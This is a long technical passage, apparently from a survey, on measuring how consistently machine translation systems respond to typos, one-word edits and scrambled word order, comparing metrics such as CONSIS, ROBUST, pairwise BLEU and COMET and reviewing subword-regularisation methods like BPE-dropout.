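| 300 | 0.02 |

A score of 0.75 is therefore the worst possible for a pair but fairly good for a group of 300. The Vietnamese groups in Bremerman and colleagues' test sets average 56 inputs and the Japanese groups more than 300, so the scores for the two languages are not strictly comparable.

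Rescaling the scores so that the minimum becomes zero does not fully solve this. Suppose a model picks between two translations at random with equal probability. With two inputs, the outputs match half the time and score 1; otherwise they score 0.75, so the average is 0.875. With hundreds of inputs, the split is close to even and the score is about 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75. After rescaling, the small group averages 0.5 and the large one nearly 0.75, though the model behaves the same way in both. It is better to draw the same number of inputs from every group.

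Another measure is the share of all pairs of outputs that agree, which the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Consistency Rate. Ten outputs form 45 pairs. If the outputs fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 identical translations, 15 pairs match within the largest group and 3 within the next, so the rate is 18/45 = 0.40. If all ten outputs differ, the rate is zero. The coin-tossing model gets 0.5 on average, however many outputs there are.

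If agreement means identical wording, CONSIST and Consistency Rate, like exact match, treat a small difference between outputs the same as a large one. Bremerman and colleagues warn that CONSIST may not work well on longer sentences, where almost every output is likely to differ from the others. They propose instead averaging the BLEU score over all pairs of outputs, which gives near-matches partial credit. The average has to include pairs of identical outputs, because otherwise a model that always gave the same translation would have no pairs to score.

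Pairwise BLEU takes much longer to compute than CONSIST, since a group of 300 inputs has 44,850 pairs. Bremerman and colleagues compared the two measures on Portuguese for four versions of a model. Both measures ranked the versions in the same order, with CONSIST scores from 47.3 to 77.6 out of 100 and pairwise BLEU scores from 53.0 to 78.3. The researchers considered this enough reason to use CONSIST. However, their sentences are short and simple, the kind that suits CONSIST best.

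*On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a system's wording varies across ten sampled translations of the same sentence. Its Group Lexical Variance Score (GLVS) pools the words of all the outputs and calculates each word's share of the pool. An output's score is the sum of the shares of its distinct words, and the group's score is the average over its outputs.

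If a group has only two outputs, "It certainly seems very likely" and "That certainly seems very likely", the pool has ten words. The four shared words each make up 0.2 of the pool, and "It" and "That" make up 0.1 each. Both outputs therefore score 0.9, or 90 on Wang and colleagues' scale, where 100 means no variation. GLVS ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" score 100. The lowest possible score depends on the size of the group. Two outputs of equal length with no words in common score about 50, and ten such outputs score about 10. This doesn't distort Wang and colleagues' main comparison, because every group in it has ten outputs.

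### Wording or meaning

All these methods compare the wording of outputs, which can reveal little about their meaning. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a paper on sign language translation, tests metrics on sentence pairs in six languages that people had rated for similarity of meaning. The average BLEU score rose only from 9 for the least similar quarter of the pairs to 14 for the clean paraphrases. A score based on whether a language model could answer questions about one text using the other rose from 9 to 72.

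A low CONSIS score therefore doesn't show whether a typo made the model change the subject or only reword its translation, since both could score almost equally low. In practice, scores are usually much higher than 14, because a model translating two nearly identical sentences tends to reuse most of its words.

Learned metrics such as COMET can compare the meaning of two outputs if the tester puts the second output where the reference normally goes. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) tested how much XCOMET-XXL, a large version of COMET, relies on the source and the reference by replacing one or the other with the wrong text in 6,902 examples. Replacing the source lowered the score by 0.042 on average, and replacing the reference lowered it by about ten times as much. The paper presents this as a fault, since a quality metric should check a translation against its source.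 It is useful for measuring consistency, however, because the score mostly reflects the comparison between the two outputs. The source still has some effect, so the tester should supply the same clean source for every comparison. Since the two outputs occupy different slots, it is also safer to score them in both orders, as with BLEU.

COMET is also sensitive to wording. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that rewording the references changed the scores but not the ranking of the systems. COMET can also miss a reversal of meaning, which is a more serious problem for consistency. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* reports that negating verbs in Indian-language texts sharply lowered COMET's score for Tamil and Telugu but left it stable for the other languages. In those other languages, two outputs that differ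 only in a "not" could pass as consistent, while a measure based on exact match would at least record a difference.

Another option is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. In some models, though, even unrelated sentences have high cosines. Tourni and Wijaya correct for this by dividing the cosine of a pair by the average cosine between each sentence and its nearest neighbours in the data. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 scores about 1.06 if the neighbours average 0.85, and 1.5 if they average 0.6. They use the score to compare translations with references and sources, but it would also work on two outputs.

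*ConsistencyChecker* (2025) uses similarity of meaning to test language models without references. It puts a text through a chain of transformations, such as translation into another language and back, and scores how well the meaning is preserved. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored highest for translation, at 98.0, and most models' scores fell as the chains grew longer. This differs from a typo test in two ways. The tester doesn't control the change to the input, because after the first round the model translates its own earlier output. The score also combines two directions of translation, so it can't show which direction lost meaning.

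Any measure of meaning adds its own errors to the result. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests of language models on various tasks, in which a program altered the input and a similarity score helped decide whether the output had changed. It concludes that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the test. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study (n = 2,976) in which existing automatic measures of the consistency of language models' answers typically didn't approximate people's judgements very well. The study did not cover translation, where readers may be stricter or more lenient about rewording.

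Anyone can recompute a string measure and see exactly which words caused a low score. Reporting both string and meaning measures is more informative than reporting either alone. Low BLEU similarity with high similarity of meaning suggests rewording. If both are low, someone should read the translations.

### What has to accompany a score

A consistency score can be interpreted only alongside the amount of noise used to produce it. Niu and colleagues tried misspelling probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 for English–German. The ranking of their models by ROBUST stayed the same, but the gaps between the models' scores widened as the noise increased. A gap measured at 0.05 therefore can't be compared with one measured at 0.2.

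CONSIS and ROBUST also depend on the share of sentences that were altered. In Niu and colleagues' letter-case test, each sentence has a 50% chance of being altered. Their baseline English–German model got a CONSIS score of 73, but the unaltered half of the sentences gave identical outputs, which match perfectly, so the altered half must have scored in the mid-forties. Unaltered sentences dilute ROBUST in the same way, and leaving them out would avoid this.

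One solution is to report results separately for each strength of perturbation. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) does this for language models that answer questions, giving the percentage of answers that changed at each strength $s$. A translation study could define $s$ as the number of misspelled words in a sentence and report separate average CONSIS scores for sentences with one, two or three misspelled words.

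The score also varies slightly by chance, depending on which sentences are in the test set. Niu and colleagues estimate this variation by bootstrap resampling. They repeatedly draw sentences from the test set at random, allowing repeats, and compute the scores on each new set. Their English–German baseline has a CONSIS score of 60.6 ± 0.8 under misspelling, where 0.8 is the standard deviation. A 95% confidence interval would extend about twice as far on each side, from roughly 59.0 to 62.2.

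For ROBUST, each resampled set should contain both the clean and the noisy translation of each sentence. The model's clean BLEU score has a standard deviation of 0.71 and its noisy score one of 0.60. If these varied independently, ROBUST would have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The figure Niu and colleagues report is lower, at 0.95, because a set of easy sentences raises both scores and the effect largely cancels in the ratio. A comparison of two models should likewise use the same sentences and the same typos for both. Resampling sentences doesn't show how much the result depends on which letters the program changed, so a careful tester would also repeat the experiment with new random typos.

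*Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes studies that vary the input from studies that run the same input repeatedly. A typo test does both at once if the system samples its output, so its score mixes the effect of the typos with random variation. Translating the unchanged source twice with the same settings and computing the similarity of the two outputs gives a baseline. Suppose two translations of the clean text have a similarity of 70, and translations of the clean and misspelled text have a similarity of 66. Only 4 of the 34 points missing from a perfect score can then be attributed to the typos.

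The baseline has to use the same measure as the test. Wang and colleagues found clear differences in wording between repeated translations but little difference in the scores for meaning, so a BLEU baseline is a poor guide to a COMET baseline. Sampling affects quality scores too. When they ranked systems by quality, the order depended largely on each system's worst translation of each sentence, so a ROBUST value based on one sample per sentence is unreliable.

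For systems that don't sample, the similarity between translations from two trainings of the same model can give a rough reference point for consistency. Two trainings of Hsu and colleagues' English–German baseline had a similarity of 72.5 on clean text, and the model's consistency under misspelling was 73.1. Misspelling one word in ten therefore changed the wording about as much as retraining the model from different random numbers.

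A baseline is still needed when the temperature is set to 0. Repeated calls to a language model can give different results even with settings that should prevent it, as *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes. *Dating the Model* (2026) attributes this to conditions that users of an online service often can't control, such as the type of processor, numerical precision and the number of requests the system handles together. Dedicated translation services seem steadier. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes services such as Google Translate as nearly deterministic on a fixed input. Translating the clean test set twice is an easy way to check whether a system's output varies.

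*Dating the Model* also examines the effect of the current date, which some systems insert into the hidden instructions that precede the user's text. A different date can change the output. When the researchers held the date fixed, the model gave identical outputs on repeated runs. A tester who translates the clean sentences on Monday and the misspelled ones on Tuesday may therefore measure the effect of the date along with that of the typos, so both sets and the baseline should be run on the same day.

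## Why a stable translation can be wrong and a changed one right

A small edit to the source can change the rest of the translation or leave it unchanged, and either result can be good or bad. Fadaee and Monz's one-word edits to German sentences provide an example of each.

| Case | Edit to the German | English before | English after | What the German means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same and right | 43 changed to 45 | "eight people were injured on Thursday" | "eight people were injured on Thursday" | eight people were injured on Thursday |
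| Same and wrong | *bereits* ("already") deleted | "Parkbank" | "Parkbank" | park bench |
| Changed and equally good | 97 changed to 101 | "in the US" | "in the United States" | in the USA |
| Changed and worse | *sehr* ("very") deleted | "I am relieved" | "I am easier" | I am relieved |
| Changed and better | *sehr* added | "I am easier" | "I am relieved" | I am relieved |

The two examples with *sehr* use the same pair of sentences. Fadaee and Monz started from a sentence that means "I am relieved and very humble", and deleting *sehr* ("very") made the translation worse. If they had started from the shorter sentence and added the word, the same two outputs would have counted as an improvement. A symmetric consistency score such as CONSIS is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish an improvement from a decline.

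A translation can also change from one error to another. One German sentence begins by describing something as a backbreaking pace. The model translated this opening as "It's a demanding child" and, after an edit elsewhere in the sentence, as "It is a hard-to-use".

A program can be perfectly consistent without translating anything. Suppose it ignores its input and always prints "It certainly seems very likely." Its output never changes, so it gets a perfect score on every measure of consistency. It also gets a perfect ROBUST score, because its BLEU scores on noisy and clean text are equal (unless both are zero, which makes their ratio undefined).

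A program that copies the English source without translating it would also score well on consistency. If typos alter one word in ten, about 90% of single words still match between the two copies, along with 81% of word pairs, 73% of three-word runs and 66% of four-word runs. That gives a BLEU score of about 77 between the outputs. Niu and colleagues' English–German translation models scored lower at this noise level, with CONSIS scores between 61 and 71. Anyone who reports a gain in consistency should therefore also report quality on clean text.

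### Does consistency guarantee robustness?

Niu and colleagues write that consistency is "sufficient but not necessary for robustness". It is not necessary because a model can change its output, for example from "the US" to "the United States", without losing any quality.

The first half is exactly true when the two outputs are identical, since they then get the same score on any metric. This covers the program that always prints the same sentence, because robustness concerns only the loss of quality. But a model's outputs are often only similar, and it is less obvious that a small difference between them guarantees a small loss of quality.

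It does if the tester measures differences with a true distance, such as the number of word edits needed to turn one text into another. A distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. As before, $y$ is the reference, and $y'$ and $y'_\delta$ are the clean and perturbed translations. One way to turn $y'_\delta$ into $y$ is to turn it into $y'$ first, so

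$$d(y'_\delta, y) \le d(y'_\delta, y') + d(y', y)$$

The same argument with the two outputs swapped gives a limit in the other direction. Together they say that the change in error can't exceed the distance between the outputs:

$$\left|\,d(y'_\delta, y) - d(y', y)\,\right| \le d(y'_\delta, y')$$

If the translations of a clean input and its perturbed version differ by 2 edits, and the clean translation is 9 edits from the reference, then the perturbed one is between 7 and 11 edits from it. Both translations may be bad even though they are similar. If the clean translation matched the reference exactly, the perturbed one would be exactly 2 edits away. High consistency is therefore evidence of quality only if the tester already knows that the clean translation is good.

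By the same inequality, if two outputs are 10 edits apart, at least one must be 5 or more edits from the reference. That output may still be correct, because the reference is only one of many correct translations.

Fadaee's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation*, gives a real case to check this against. The English sentence was "Mr Ivanov took up the post in December", followed by a year. With 2012, the model produced *Herr Ivanov hat den Beitrag im Dezember 2012 übernommen*. With 2013, it produced *Herr Ivanov nahm den Beitrag im Dezember 2013 auf*. Apart from the year, the outputs are 2 edits apart. The reference is *Ivanov nahm den Posten im Dezember an*, with the matching year after *Dezember*. The first output is 4 edits from the reference and the second is 3, so the error changed by 1, which is within the limit of 2 set by the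 distance between the outputs.

The BLEU score, however, nearly doubled, from 23 to 44, even though the worst mistake remained. Both outputs translate "post" as *Beitrag*, which means a contribution or a blog post, never a job.

Subtracting BLEU from 100 doesn't give a true distance, because the result can violate the triangle inequality. "We sold the house today." and "They sold the house today." have a BLEU score of 76, so they are 24 apart. Changing the full stop in the second sentence to an exclamation mark gives a third sentence, which is 24 from the second. But the first and third have a BLEU score of 51, so they are 49 apart, more than the 48 that the triangle inequality allows. The excess is tiny in this example, but it means that a high CONSIS score doesn't strictly limit the loss of BLEU.

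More seriously, neither BLEU nor edit distance measures meaning. An invented example is the translation "Patients who already take medicine for high blood pressure should not use this spray for more than three days running." If a typo in the source makes the model drop the "not", the new translation gives dangerous advice, yet it is one edit from the original translation and the BLEU score between the two is 87. If the typo instead makes the model write "medication" for "medicine", the translation is as good as before, and the BLEU score is again 87. In a test set of a few thousand sentences, one dropped "not" would have no visible effect on the overall score.

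Machine translation systems do sometimes drop a negation. Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, studied how entries in the 2018 and 2019 WMT contests handled negation. One Turkish sentence meant that people shouldn't run for public office if they can't take heat from voters. The best system translated the advice for such people as "you're a candidate for state duty". A model that left out the "not" when translating both the clean sentence and a misspelled version would be perfectly consistent, though both translations would be wrong.

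Human judges often gave negated sentences lower scores. For the best Lithuanian–English system, the average was 0.262 without negation and 0.093 with it, on a scale where 0 is an annotator's average rating. But the best Kazakh–English system scored higher on negated sentences (0.326 compared with 0.264). Hossain and colleagues looked for negation only in the English text, so they may have missed some cases where the other language expresses it differently.

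Consistency and robustness are usually correlated when measured over whole test sets. Niu and colleagues compared three models for each language pair at four levels of each type of noise, and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 between CONSIS and ROBUST within each pair. They conclude that, for models of this kind, consistency can be used as a proxy for robustness when there is no reference translation.

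Those correlations probably overstate how useful consistency is for picking the better model. More noise lowers both scores, so varying the noise level produces a strong correlation even if the two scores rank the models differently. At a fixed noise level, though, the two scores ranked the models the same way in nearly every test.

Comparisons between types of noise are less reliable. The Finnish–English baseline lost 12.5% of its BLEU score to misspellings and 14.8% to changes of letter case, but its consistency was higher for letter case (75 compared with 70). Comparisons between languages can mislead even more. The English–French and English–Japanese baselines both lost 18% of their BLEU scores to misspellings, but their CONSIS scores were 72 for French and 55 for Japanese. From the consistency scores alone, a tester would wrongly conclude that misspellings had harmed the Japanese model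 much more.

### How often a one-word edit changes quality

Fadaee and Monz's 2020 study is useful here because people judged some of the translations. The researchers altered news sentences from the 2013 to 2018 WMT test sets and translated them with a recurrent network and a Transformer, both trained on the 2017 WMT data. Major changes appeared in the output in 18% of cases for the recurrent network and 13% for the Transformer, but these figures alone don't measure how often quality suffered.

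They tried to choose edits that would affect only one spot. For deletions, they removed one of the 50 most frequent English adverbs from the source and its German equivalent from the reference. They inserted a word only where it was common in the WMT data between the same four neighbours, two on each side. Its share of all the single words found in that position had to be above a threshold. They left out negation because adding or removing it can restructure the whole translation. Changing numbers occasionally produced an impossible date such as October 34th, but this shouldn't make a sentence harder to translate.

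The sentence about being relieved has four versions, because *sehr* can go before either adjective, before both, or before neither. The Transformer translated *erleichtert* correctly in only one of them. In the others it wrote "easier", "very much easier" and "very easy". The model could evidently produce the right word, but a common adverb elsewhere in the sentence was enough to make it choose a wrong one.

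Eight PhD students judged 400 randomly chosen cases. Their native languages were English, Dutch and Chinese, and the task didn't require German. In the first round, they saw two versions of a sentence with their translations and marked the differences. They labelled changes that the edit to the sentence didn't call for as a new word form, a new order, a paraphrase, an added or dropped word, or something else. Paraphrases and added or dropped words made up most of these changes. In the second round, they also saw the reference translations and ranked the two translations by quality.

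The edit changed translation quality in 26% of cases for the recurrent network and 19% for the Transformer. Few cases with minor differences between outputs contained any change that the edit didn't require. The Transformer had slightly fewer major changes, but more of them affected quality.

These percentages count any difference in quality, whether for better or worse, and neither the paper nor Fadaee's thesis reports how many of the edits improved the translation. The thesis calls the changes harmful, which is true in the sense that users can't predict which version of a sentence will get the worse translation. But if some edits helped, 26% is too high as a measure of average loss.

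The gap of 7 percentage points between the two networks is also uncertain. If half of the 400 cases came from each, its 95% margin of error is about 8 points. Judges who don't know German have to rely on the reference, so they may have marked down some correct translations that were worded differently from it.

Fadaee and Monz suspect that the models lack *compositionality*, the ability to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. A model with this ability should translate "Mary is 10 years old" and "Mary is 11 years old" in nearly the same way, whether or not the translations are accurate.

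In the closest follow-up, *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) tested this idea directly with a different language pair and different edits. They trained five English–Dutch Transformers on each of three datasets, containing 1 million, about 9 million and 69 million sentence pairs, and averaged the results. In one test, they replaced a noun and counted the translations as consistent if only one word differed, ignoring the choice between the Dutch articles *de* and *het*. In another, they joined two sentences with "and", changed the first, and checked whether the translation of the second stayed the same.

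Consistency was generally low in both tests, and it was about the same whether the edit was in the same sentence or in the one before the "and". Since a translation counts as consistent only if the wording stays identical, low scores alone don't show that quality suffered. Dankers and colleagues report that some of the changes were mistakes and others reflected the natural variation of language.

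They also found that models trained on more data were more consistent. This suggests that a fair part of the inconsistency in the models trained on less data was a weakness. Natural variation alone might have produced the opposite result, because a model that has seen more text has seen more ways of saying the same thing. The models trained on more data also translated better, with BLEU scores rising from 20.6 to 24.4 to 25.8, so consistency and quality rose together here.

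A third test used pairs of British and American words such as "aubergine" and "eggplant", or "doughnut" and "donut". Swapping one for the other should not change the Dutch translation. More training data again helped, but the scores varied widely between pairs.

Dankers and colleagues also point out that a one-word edit can rightly change the translation of a distant word. In "these dates are perfect for our dish", the dates are fruit. If "dish" becomes "wedding", they are days on a calendar, and Dutch needs a different noun. A model that translated each part separately might keep the word for the fruit, which would look consistent but be wrong.

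### When the source is scrambled

For a typo, most people want the model to guess what the writer meant. When the word order is unusual, it is less clear that the writer made a mistake. Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Ungrammatical Translations*, scrambled English sentences and asked whether a model restores a normal sentence and translates that, or translates the words in the order given, which they call faithfulness.

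They used 16 ways of reordering words without adding or removing any. Some ignored grammar, such as reversing the sentence or shuffling one half of it. Others swapped words of the same type, such as nouns with nouns. The rest rearranged the tree of grammatical relations between the words. Reversing "Tom said he couldn't find a decent place to live" gives a string that ends in "he said Tom". Swapping its nouns gives "Tom said a decent place couldn't find he to live", which is odd but has its own meaning.

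Each scrambled sentence gets two scores. The program scrambles the reference in the same way as the source, which gives a second reference $y_\delta$. It then compares the translation with both:

$$\beta_1 = \text{average of } \text{BLEU}(y'_\delta,\, y), \qquad \beta_2 = \text{average of } \text{BLEU}(y'_\delta,\, y_\delta)$$

A high $\beta_1$ means that the translation is close to the normal reference, and a high $\beta_2$ means that it is scrambled in the way the source was. Parthasarathi and colleagues call a high $\beta_1$ robustness, but $\beta_1$ is the quality score on altered text, and they don't divide it by the score on clean text as Niu and colleagues do.

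They tested four models: one from the OPUS collection, the multilingual model mBART50, and two sizes of M2M-100. All four models translated from English into German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. On the whole, $\beta_1$ was higher than $\beta_2$, so the models tended to restore the original word order. They did so most when the program shuffled only small words such as prepositions and articles. They came closest to faithful translation when the program reversed the whole sentence or mirrored its grammatical tree.

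Models restored short sentences better than long ones. The quality of a model's translation of a clean sentence correlated moderately with its quality on the scrambled version, but only weakly with faithfulness.

However, the comparison of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ is biased towards finding restoration. If a program shuffles the English words and the German reference separately at random, the two new orders are unrelated. Even a perfect word-for-word translation of the scrambled English would then match few word runs in the scrambled German. Reversal and mirroring follow fixed rules, so the second reference makes more sense for them, which may be one reason the models looked most faithful on those changes. Another may be that these changes disrupt the sentence so much that the models have less to restore it from.

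Mild changes have the opposite problem. Swapping only two small words leaves most of the sentence intact, so a faithful translation would also overlap heavily with the normal reference.

The results for single languages are shaky. Japanese translations were more faithful than the others for three of the models, but the OPUS model restored Japanese more than any other language. The OPUS model's BLEU score on clean Japanese was 69, while the other models scored between 7 and 10, and Parthasarathi and colleagues think its training data was too similar to the test sentences. An earlier version of the study, *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues, 2021), covered only OPUS models and reported clean scores of 40 for Japanese and 32 for Chinese, compared with 69 and 8 in the final version.

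The learned metrics BLEURT and BERTScore (which compares texts using a language model's embeddings) failed to detect many flaws in the translations, so the researchers based their analysis on BLEU. A metric that doesn't penalize rewording can also fail to penalize misplaced words, so a consistency test that relies on it may miss these errors.

In a small share of cases, the scrambled sentence got a higher score than the clean one. With the OPUS model, "He said he would come tomorrow" scored 47 in Russian, and "come he said would He tomorrow" scored 100. The second translation may not be better, because the first could have been correct but worded differently from the reference. The score for the larger M2M-100 model's German translation of "I know who you are" also rose, from 43 to 100, when the sentence was scrambled.

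In one of the listed examples, the program kept the word order and only put spaces before the apostrophe and the full stop in "I'll tell him this afternoon.", yet the Russian score rose from 0 to 54. The other scrambled examples contain similar spaces, as in "could n't", so the scores reflect spacing as well as word order.

Later work on language models outside translation supports the finding that models can often recover the original sentence. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could restore sentences even when all the letters in every word were scrambled, a task that was very hard for people and for other models at the time. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) found that language models accept scrambled text more readily when word order carries little information and the words themselves show how they belong together.

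That suggests restoration is safe when the words fit together in only a few sensible ways, as "Tom", "place", "decent" and "live" do. But swapping the nouns in "The man bit the dog" gives another grammatical sentence that is much more common. If a newspaper reports that a man bit a dog and the model writes that the dog bit the man, the model has mistranslated a correct sentence. In a noun-swapping test where the clean sentence was about a dog biting a man, the same mistake would get full marks for both consistency and $\beta_1$.

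Parthasarathi and colleagues give two more examples where faithfulness is preferable. A language learner who has put the words in the wrong order could see the mistake in a faithful translation but not in a restored one. A poet may choose an unusual order for rhythm or rhyme. Someone who mistypes a message on a phone, however, probably wants a restored translation. The researchers would like users to be able to choose between the two kinds, but they note that nobody had yet found a clear way to train a model to offer that choice.

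## Training with random word splits

One wrong letter can replace a familiar subword with several unfamiliar ones. Subword regularisation can prepare a model for this without adding typos to its training data. It splits the same correctly spelled word into different pieces at different points in the data, while the text and the vocabulary of pieces stay the same.

### Skipping merges

The most common way to split words is byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in the training text, and joins it into a new piece. It repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough, and records the joins, called merges, in order. To split a word, the tokenizer starts with the word's single characters and repeatedly applies the earliest merge on the list that fits, until none fits.

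Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, show how this process tokenizes the word "unrelated". The tokenizer first joins *r* and *e*, then *a* and *t*, *e* and *d*, and *u* and *n*, which leaves *un re l at ed*. The next three merges produce *ated*, *rel* and *related*, and the eighth produces the whole word. The result is the same every time, so the model always receives "unrelated" as one piece.

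BPE-dropout changes how the tokenizer chooses each merge. Before each merge, the tokenizer lists all the merges that fit and drops each one with probability $p$, usually 0.1. It applies the earliest one left and then makes a new list, on which a dropped merge can reappear. It stops when it has dropped every merge on the list or when none fit. "Unrelated" can then also be split as *un rel ated*, *un relat ed* or *u n relate d*. If $p$ is 0, the method is ordinary BPE, and if $p$ is 1, it splits every word into letters.

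A skipped merge can still be applied at a later step, so the usual split may remain by far the most common. Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024), in *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, counted the splits of "tokenization" at $p = 0.1$. The usual split, *to ken ization*, occurred 97.77% of the time, and the next most common, *to ke n ization*, 1.89%. "Unrelated" should vary more, because only one merge is available at each of the last two steps. Once the tokenizer has reached *un related*, it has a 10% chance of stopping there.

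Provilkov and colleagues use random splits in training and ordinary BPE in translation. With a high $p$, their models couldn't translate at all, because they had trained on words split almost into single letters and were then given whole words. Chinese and Japanese needed a $p$ of 0.6 to lengthen the sequences by the same factor as in other languages, about 1.25. Translation takes about as long as before, but training can take longer. On 4 million English–French sentence pairs, the model needed 321,000 training batches with random splits in the source text and 100,000 with ordinary BPE.

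### Sampling among splits

Kudo (2018) introduced the idea a year earlier in *Subword Regularization*, using a different tokenizer, which gives every piece a probability. The probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. In Kudo's example, the tokenizer can split "Hello world" in several ways, including *Hell o world* and *H ello world*. The network receives the first as the numbers 13586, 137 and 255 and the second as 320, 7363 and 255, so only the last number is the same.

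During training, the tokenizer takes the $l$ most probable splits of a sentence and draws one of them at random. The chance of drawing split $x_i$ is

$$\frac{P(x_i)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{l} P(x_j)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how strongly the draw favours probable splits. Suppose there are only two splits and one is ten times as probable as the other. With $\alpha = 1$, the tokenizer draws the likelier one 91% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a value that Kudo often used, this falls to 56%, and with $\alpha = 0$ the two are equally likely. Kudo released the method in a program called SentencePiece, and Niu and colleagues use that name for the method itself.

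One of Kudo's experiments shows how much the split alone matters to a model trained in the ordinary way, on one split per sentence. The software translated each sentence from its 64 most probable splits and kept the translation with the best score. The ordinary English–German model dropped from 24.50 to 22.73 BLEU, although the source text was the same. A model trained on random splits stayed at 25.0.

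Language models can have the same weakness. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested the small language model Llama-1b on puzzles about the letters in words. Unusual splits reduced its accuracy by 29.8%, but after further training on random splits, its accuracy barely depended on the split. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reported that models trained to follow instructions coped with text split into single letters, while the same models before that training couldn't write sensible answers to it.

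Researchers disagree about how varied the splits should be. Kudo's results got worse when all possible splits of a sentence were equally likely. Cognetta and colleagues got better results by making all splits of a word equally likely, but they kept the ordinary split for most words. On English–German, with only 150,000 sentence pairs, ordinary BPE scored 28.44 BLEU, BPE-dropout 29.37, and their method, applied to a quarter of the words, 30.16. They didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant. They also measured only translation quality, so it is unknown whether more varied splits would make translations more consistent.

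### Why a misspelled word looks less foreign

Suppose someone leaves out the *a* in "unrelated". The table shows how a tokenizer with only the eight merges described above would split "unrelted". A real tokenizer has thousands of merges and might join some of these pieces.

| Word | Method | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| unrelated | Ordinary BPE | *unrelated* |
| unrelated | BPE-dropout, one result | *un rel ated* |
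| unrelated | BPE-dropout, another result | *un relat ed* |
| unrelted | Ordinary BPE | *un rel t ed* |

In training with ordinary BPE, the pieces *un*, *rel* and *ed* may occur in other words, but they never occur in "unrelated". With BPE-dropout, *un* and *rel* occur in one split of the word and *ed* in another, so training has already linked three of the four pieces in the misspelled word to the right translation.

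Provilkov and colleagues looked for signs of this in the numbers their networks learned for each piece. In the model trained with ordinary BPE, the pieces closest to *withdra* included the unrelated "aimed", "molecules" and "aromatic". In the BPE-dropout model, the closest pieces were *withd*, "withdrawal" and "withdraw". Over the whole vocabulary, the share of four-letter sequences that neighbouring pieces had in common with the original piece was 0.18 with ordinary BPE and 0.29 with BPE-dropout.

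The explanation also fits a finding in *TokSuite* (2025), which compares language models with different tokenizers. Tokenizers that keep whole words together tended to be more vulnerable to noise than those that split words into smaller pieces, because one wrong character could break a familiar word into an unfamiliar combination of pieces.

To test translation directly, Provilkov and colleagues changed, inserted or removed a letter in about one source word in ten. They had not added any misspellings to the training data.

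| Model | BLEU, clean: BPE / BPE-dropout | BLEU, misspelled: BPE / BPE-dropout |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 27.41 / 28.01 | 24.45 / 26.03 |
| German–English | 32.69 / 34.19 | 29.71 / 32.03 |
| English–French, 4 million pairs | 33.38 / 33.85 | 30.30 / 32.13 |
| English–French, 16 million pairs | 34.37 / 34.82 | 31.23 / 32.94 |

BPE-dropout helped more on misspelled text than on clean text in every row of the table. With 16 million sentence pairs, its advantage was 0.45 points on clean text and 1.71 on misspelled text. These scores show that the translations of misspelled text improved, but they don't measure how much the output changed.

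### Results in eight translation directions

Niu and colleagues measured both. They trained models to translate German, French, Finnish and Japanese to and from English, using a standard design called Transformer-base. The training sets ranged from 2.9 million sentence pairs for Finnish to 29.3 million for German. For each direction, they compared ordinary BPE, BPE-dropout and SentencePiece.

Their version of SentencePiece was weaker than Kudo's because they drew one split for each source sentence before training, whereas Kudo drew a new one every time the model saw the sentence. Common words still appeared with several splits, since they occur in many sentences, but the results may understate what the method can do.

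The table gives their results for misspellings. ROBUST is the percentage of the clean BLEU score that remains on misspelled text, and CONSIS is the two-way BLEU score between the outputs for clean and misspelled text. Each cell lists the values for ordinary BPE, BPE-dropout and SentencePiece, in that order.

| Direction | Clean BLEU | ROBUST | CONSIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 39.70 / 39.65 / 39.85 | 74.0 / 83.6 / 80.0 | 60.6 / 70.7 / 66.4 |
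| German–English | 40.01 / 40.16 / 40.25 | 83.7 / 89.6 / 87.6 | 71.5 / 78.3 / 74.1 |
| English–French | 41.47 / 40.72 / 41.05 | 82.0 / 88.4 / 84.7 | 71.6 / 78.5 / 75.3 |
| French–English | 39.24 / 39.22 / 39.14 | 83.1 / 88.5 / 85.4 | 73.1 / 79.3 / 75.3 |
| English–Finnish | 20.43 / 20.01 / 20.63 | 74.4 / 87.0 / 81.1 | 52.8 / 63.6 / 57.5 |
| Finnish–English | 24.31 / 24.51 / 24.67 | 87.5 / 91.4 / 88.8 | 70.1 / 75.2 / 70.6 |
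| English–Japanese | 24.28 / 24.11 / 22.63 | 81.7 / 91.3 / 87.7 | 54.8 / 63.2 / 61.3 |
| Japanese–English | 22.80 / 22.21 / 22.99 | 79.8 / 85.1 / 82.5 | 52.3 / 56.4 / 56.4 |

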